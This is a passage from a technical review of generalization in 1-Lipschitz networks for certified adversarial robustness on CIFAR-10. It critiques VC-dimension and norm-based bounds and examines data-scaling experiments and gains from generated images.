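For images, though, the number of points that fit is enormous. In n dimensions, the volume argument gives at least (1/2m)ⁿ · vol(X)/vol(B) points, where X is the input set and B is the unit ball. (The paper prints 1/m in place of 1/2m, which overlooks the spacing of 2m.) For CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, a margin of m = 0.2 gives about 10⁴⁶⁸⁸ points, or about 10⁵⁶¹³ with the printed formula. Both far exceed the 50,000 images in the training set.

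A larger margin helps only when it is far larger than networks achieve. The VC dimension is above 50,000 for every margin below about 6.7, but Lai and colleagues found no CIFAR-10 training image with a margin above 2.0. The guarantee needs an upper limit on the VC dimension, and the paper's upper limit, which has 3/m in place of 1/2m, falls to 50,000 only at a margin of about 40. No 1-Lipschitz function can reach that margin on both classes, because two images are at most 55.4 apart, so their margins cannot both exceed 27.7.

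Natural images take up only a small part of the space of all pixel values, so these figures overstate the problem. Under the power law with 28 dimensions, it would still take about 10⁴² images to bring the typical nearest neighbour to a distance of 0.4, where a margin of 0.2 starts to restrict the labels. The HKR network certified most of its randomly labelled training images, which shows how little the margin restricts the labels in practice.

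Proposition 6 is correct, but the advice about size doesn't follow from it for any realistic number of images. Béthune and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the architecture, which they get by counting the linear pieces that pairwise sorting creates. For W neurons, this bound is (n + 1) · 2^W up to a constant. With two layers of 1,024 neurons, 2^W is about 10⁶¹⁶.

### Bounds based on the norms of the weights

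Another family of bounds, usually cited to Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) and Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018), depends on the weights of the particular network. These bounds grow with the norms of the weight matrices and shrink as the training set and the margin grow. They seem well suited to 1-Lipschitz networks with orthogonal layers, because every layer has spectral norm 1 and the product of these norms is therefore also 1.

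However, such bounds also contain matrix norms that add up contributions from all rows or columns. An orthogonal matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has a spectral norm of 1, but its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is √1,024 = 32. Its column lengths add up to 1,024. A bound that multiplies the Frobenius norms of ten such layers contains a factor of 32¹⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵. Adding column lengths over the layers gives a much smaller factor, but even one layer contributes 1,024, which exceeds the factor of √50,000 ≈ 224 gained from 50,000 images.

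Some dependence on network size is unavoidable. Suppose the gap were at most the length of the inputs times L/√N for 1-Lipschitz networks of every size, where N is the number of training images. CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 14 after subtracting the mean, so with L = 1 these networks could match random signs on the training images with an average score of at most about 14/224 ≈ 0.06. The signed distance function for random labels has a score of more than 4 on a typical image, because its score is at least half the distance to the nearest neighbour. Large enough sorting networks can approximate that function, so a bound that ignores network size is too small by a factor of about 70.

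### The L/√N argument in LiST

Chiron and colleagues use a bound of this kind to justify the last phase of LiST, which returns the held-out images to the training set with L fixed. They cite the work on norm-controlled networks for a complexity of order L/√N. Training on all the images instead of 90% of them multiplies this complexity by √0.9 ≈ 0.95. They conclude that the last phase "cannot harm generalization", but add that the argument doesn't guarantee better test results.

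The objection about size doesn't affect the ratio, because the architecture is the same in both phases and the missing factors cancel. But a smaller upper bound on the gap doesn't imply a smaller gap, especially when the bound is far larger than any gap a network could have. The measured effect is small and mostly positive. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 57.0% to 57.3%, while the average calibration error worsened slightly, from 1.52 to 1.61 points.

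Their results at different dataset sizes offer a better test of L/√N. The calibrated L rose from 5.2 with 1,000 training images to 34.7 with 50,000. Dividing each L by √N gives 0.16 for 1,000 images, 0.18 for 5,000, 0.16 for 10,000, 0.17 for 25,000 and 0.16 for 50,000. If L/√N determined how well the networks generalize, 50 times as much data would have made almost no difference, but clean accuracy on new images rose from 52.5% to 86.9%.

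The near-constant ratio still suggests that L/√N may be a reasonable rule of thumb for the gap in loss, since LiST sets L by the network's confidence on held-out images. The constant would depend on the dataset and the network. Five data points from one architecture can't establish this rule, and even if it held, it wouldn't predict accuracy.

### The constraint as a regularizer

The idea that a Lipschitz constraint improves generalization is older than most work on certificates. In *Regularisation of neural networks by enforcing Lipschitz continuity* (2021), Gouk, Frank, Pfahringer and Cree treated the constraint as regularization, meant to reduce overfitting in ordinary training. Béthune and colleagues quote Gouk et al.'s claim that adjusting the Lipschitz constant controls how well a network generalizes, and present their own theorems as a proof of it.

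The consistency theorem holds for every fixed L, so it can't show that a small L is better than a large one. The claim is correct for the loss gap, which the constraint limits in proportion to sL. For accuracy on new images, the LiST paper's results at full dataset size are evidence against the claim, since clean test accuracy rose as L increased from 1 to 128 and was higher still without a constraint. The constraint might still help clean accuracy when images are scarce, but the paper includes no unconstrained networks trained on the smaller subsets.

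### What doubling the data does

Prach and Lampert tested how much 1-Lipschitz networks gain from more training data, since networks that generalized unusually well should need fewer images than others. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and scaled the number of epochs in inverse proportion to the subset's size, so that every network got the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points to certified test accuracy at radius 36/255.

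They repeated the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Taken together, the curves are S-shaped. Certified accuracy stays near chance with very little data, then rises in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset size, and flattens as it nears 100%. A fully connected network and a convolutional network performed about equally well when trained for long enough, whereas in ordinary image classification convolutions have a clear advantage because they build in knowledge about images.

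Prach and Lampert suggest two possible reasons why accuracy grows with the logarithm of the training set size, n. First, the prediction on a test image may depend only on a few useful training images, such as its nearest neighbours. The chance that the nth image is one of them is then of order 1/n, and these chances add up to a logarithm. Second, accuracy may depend on the distance to the nearest training image, which falls roughly in proportion to log n over this range.

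### Why robust learning can need more data

Prach and Lampert also prove that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. Their proof constructs such a case, for example with 50,000 training examples.

1. Each input has 23 numbers. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives 2²² ≈ 4.2 million combinations.
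2. A fixed but randomly chosen rule assigns a label, +1 or −1, to every combination.
3. The last number equals the label times a tiny constant δ.

An accurate classifier is easy to learn, because the sign of the last number always gives the label. A robust classifier also exists. It applies the rule to the signs of the first 22 numbers, which no perturbation smaller than 1 can change. But an attacker can erase the last number with a perturbation of size δ, so to be robust, a learner has to discover the rule from examples. The rule is random and the training set contains at most 1.2% of the sign combinations, so the learner can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy is at most about 50.6% on average.

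Any two combinations here are at least 2 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz function can fit all 50,000 examples with a radius of about 1 each. That function has near-perfect certified accuracy on the training data but does little better than guessing under attack on new data. Consistency still holds, but it improves accuracy on new data only once the training set covers most of the 4.2 million combinations.

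The theorem describes a worst case, and real images have far more structure than a random rule. Prach and Lampert looked for a milder version of the effect in CIFAR-10. They kept only the first 16 principal components and the low-variance ones from 513 onward. An ordinary network trained on these images reached 86% test accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network reached 65% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on the training images but only 35% on the test images. The first 16 components let a network fit the training set robustly without learning much that generalizes, and a robust classifier can't use the low-variance ones. The components in between carry enough robust information to raise certified test accuracy to 62% on the full images.

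### Generated images and the generalization gap

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues trained four published architectures with extra images from a diffusion model in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023). The conference version is titled *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024). The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, and they chose the generated images at random, without filtering them with a classifier. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, 70% of them generated, so any gain came from more varied images, not from more computation per epoch.

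LOT and GloroNet (the group's name for LiResNet) certify Euclidean radii of 36/255. The ℓ∞-distance network and SortNet, which sorts values within each layer, certify against changes of up to 8/255 in every input value. The table gives clean and certified test accuracy before and after adding generated images, in the amount that gave the best certified result.

| Network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
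| LOT, large | 76.6% → 81.4% | 64.4% → 69.1% |
| GloroNet, large | 79.3% → 80.3% | 65.2% → 68.1% |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 57.2% → 62.0% | 34.0% → 37.5% |
| SortNet with dropout | 53.4% → 53.3% | 39.7% → 41.3% |
| SortNet without dropout | 56.1% → 54.4% | 37.4% → 41.7% |

Certified accuracy rose for every network. One million generated images usually helped almost as much as ten million. Once generated images were added, training for longer had the most consistent effect. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or learning rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so the smallest differences mean little.

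Networks that had a larger generalization gap (clean training accuracy minus clean test accuracy) when trained without generated images gained more from adding them. This relation had a similar slope for all four architectures but a different starting level for each. Generated data removed most of the gap.

SortNet gives the clearest example. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduces overfitting. Without generated images, removing dropout widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered certified accuracy by 2.3 points. With generated images, the network without dropout did slightly better than the one with it. Its clean test accuracy fell by 1.7 points, so the gap must have closed because training accuracy came down. The gain came from larger certified radii on new images, whereas in LOT it came from more correct predictions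 with similar radii.

Generated images raise certified accuracy much less than the same number of real ones would. A million extra real images would make the dataset about 21 times as large, which is 4.4 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, certified accuracy would rise by 22 points if the logarithmic trend continued that far. The largest gain in Hu and colleagues' mixture experiment on CIFAR-10 was 8.9 points, about what the trend predicts for a real dataset 3.4 times as large. The smaller gain is unsurprising because the diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 photographs.

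### How a network can underfit and still need more data

Hu and colleagues describe leading Lipschitz-based methods as prone to underfitting, yet their own networks improved a great deal with generated images. In their 2023 paper on the N-function, Prach and Lampert wrote that fitting the training data generally seems to be harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalizing. A year later they concluded that capacity wasn't limiting performance, which depended mostly on the data.

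These statements are compatible because a network can underfit and overfit at the same time. Its shortfall from 100% accuracy on new images, whether plain or certified, is its shortfall on the training images plus the further drop on new images, and both can be large. Few papers report the training figures needed to separate the two, but these figures are available for the cases below. The SortNet training accuracies are the test accuracies plus the reported gaps.

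| Network and measure | Training | New images | Missing in training | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, clean | 100% | 94% | 0 | 6 |
| 1-Lipschitz network, certified at 36/255 | 93% | 62% | 7 | 31 |
| The same on 16 principal components | 64% | 31% | 36 | 33 |
| SortNet with dropout, clean | 57.5% | 53.4% | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| SortNet without dropout, clean | 69.0% | 56.1% | 31.0 | 12.9 |

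The first three rows come from Prach and Lampert's CIFAR-10 experiments with data augmentation. Their 1-Lipschitz network certifies 93% of its training images and 62% of new ones. This certified gap of 31 points is about five times the ordinary network's clean gap. The comparison mixes two measures, and a certified gap can mislead on its own, because an ordinary network has a certified gap of zero when it certifies no images in training or testing. But the 1-Lipschitz network doesn't generalize unusually well by the measure it was trained for.

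SortNet, by contrast, misclassifies nearly a third of its training images even without dropout, and its accuracy is another 12.9 points lower on new images. It therefore shows signs of both underfitting, in its low training accuracy, and overfitting, in the gap.

Some of the underfitting also comes from having little data. Researchers choose the logit scale, offset, augmentation and dropout that give the best certified accuracy on images outside the training set. With 50,000 images, the best settings often keep the network from fitting the training set closely. More images make fitting closely less harmful, so researchers can relax these settings. For example, they removed dropout from SortNet, and LiST's calibrated L rises with dataset size.

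Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to generated images being easier, which frees up capacity for the robust boundary. This may account for part of the gain, but if it were the main reason, one would expect the networks that have the most trouble fitting their training images to gain most. In SortNet, the version with dropout had lower training accuracy but gained only 1.6 points of certified accuracy, while the version without dropout gained 4.3. Across the four architectures, the gain also rose with the generalization gap.

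At 50,000 images, a lack of data limits certified accuracy more than a lack of parameters does, but with a million images the network's size limits it again. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size on up to a million generated images, and the gains from adding images shrank as the dataset grew. They note that the lower quality of generated images may be part of the reason, and that Hu and colleagues obtained further gains with a carefully designed network and training setup. In *LipNeXt*, generated images prevented robust overfitting in the larger networks, which is also consistent with a lack of data having limited them.
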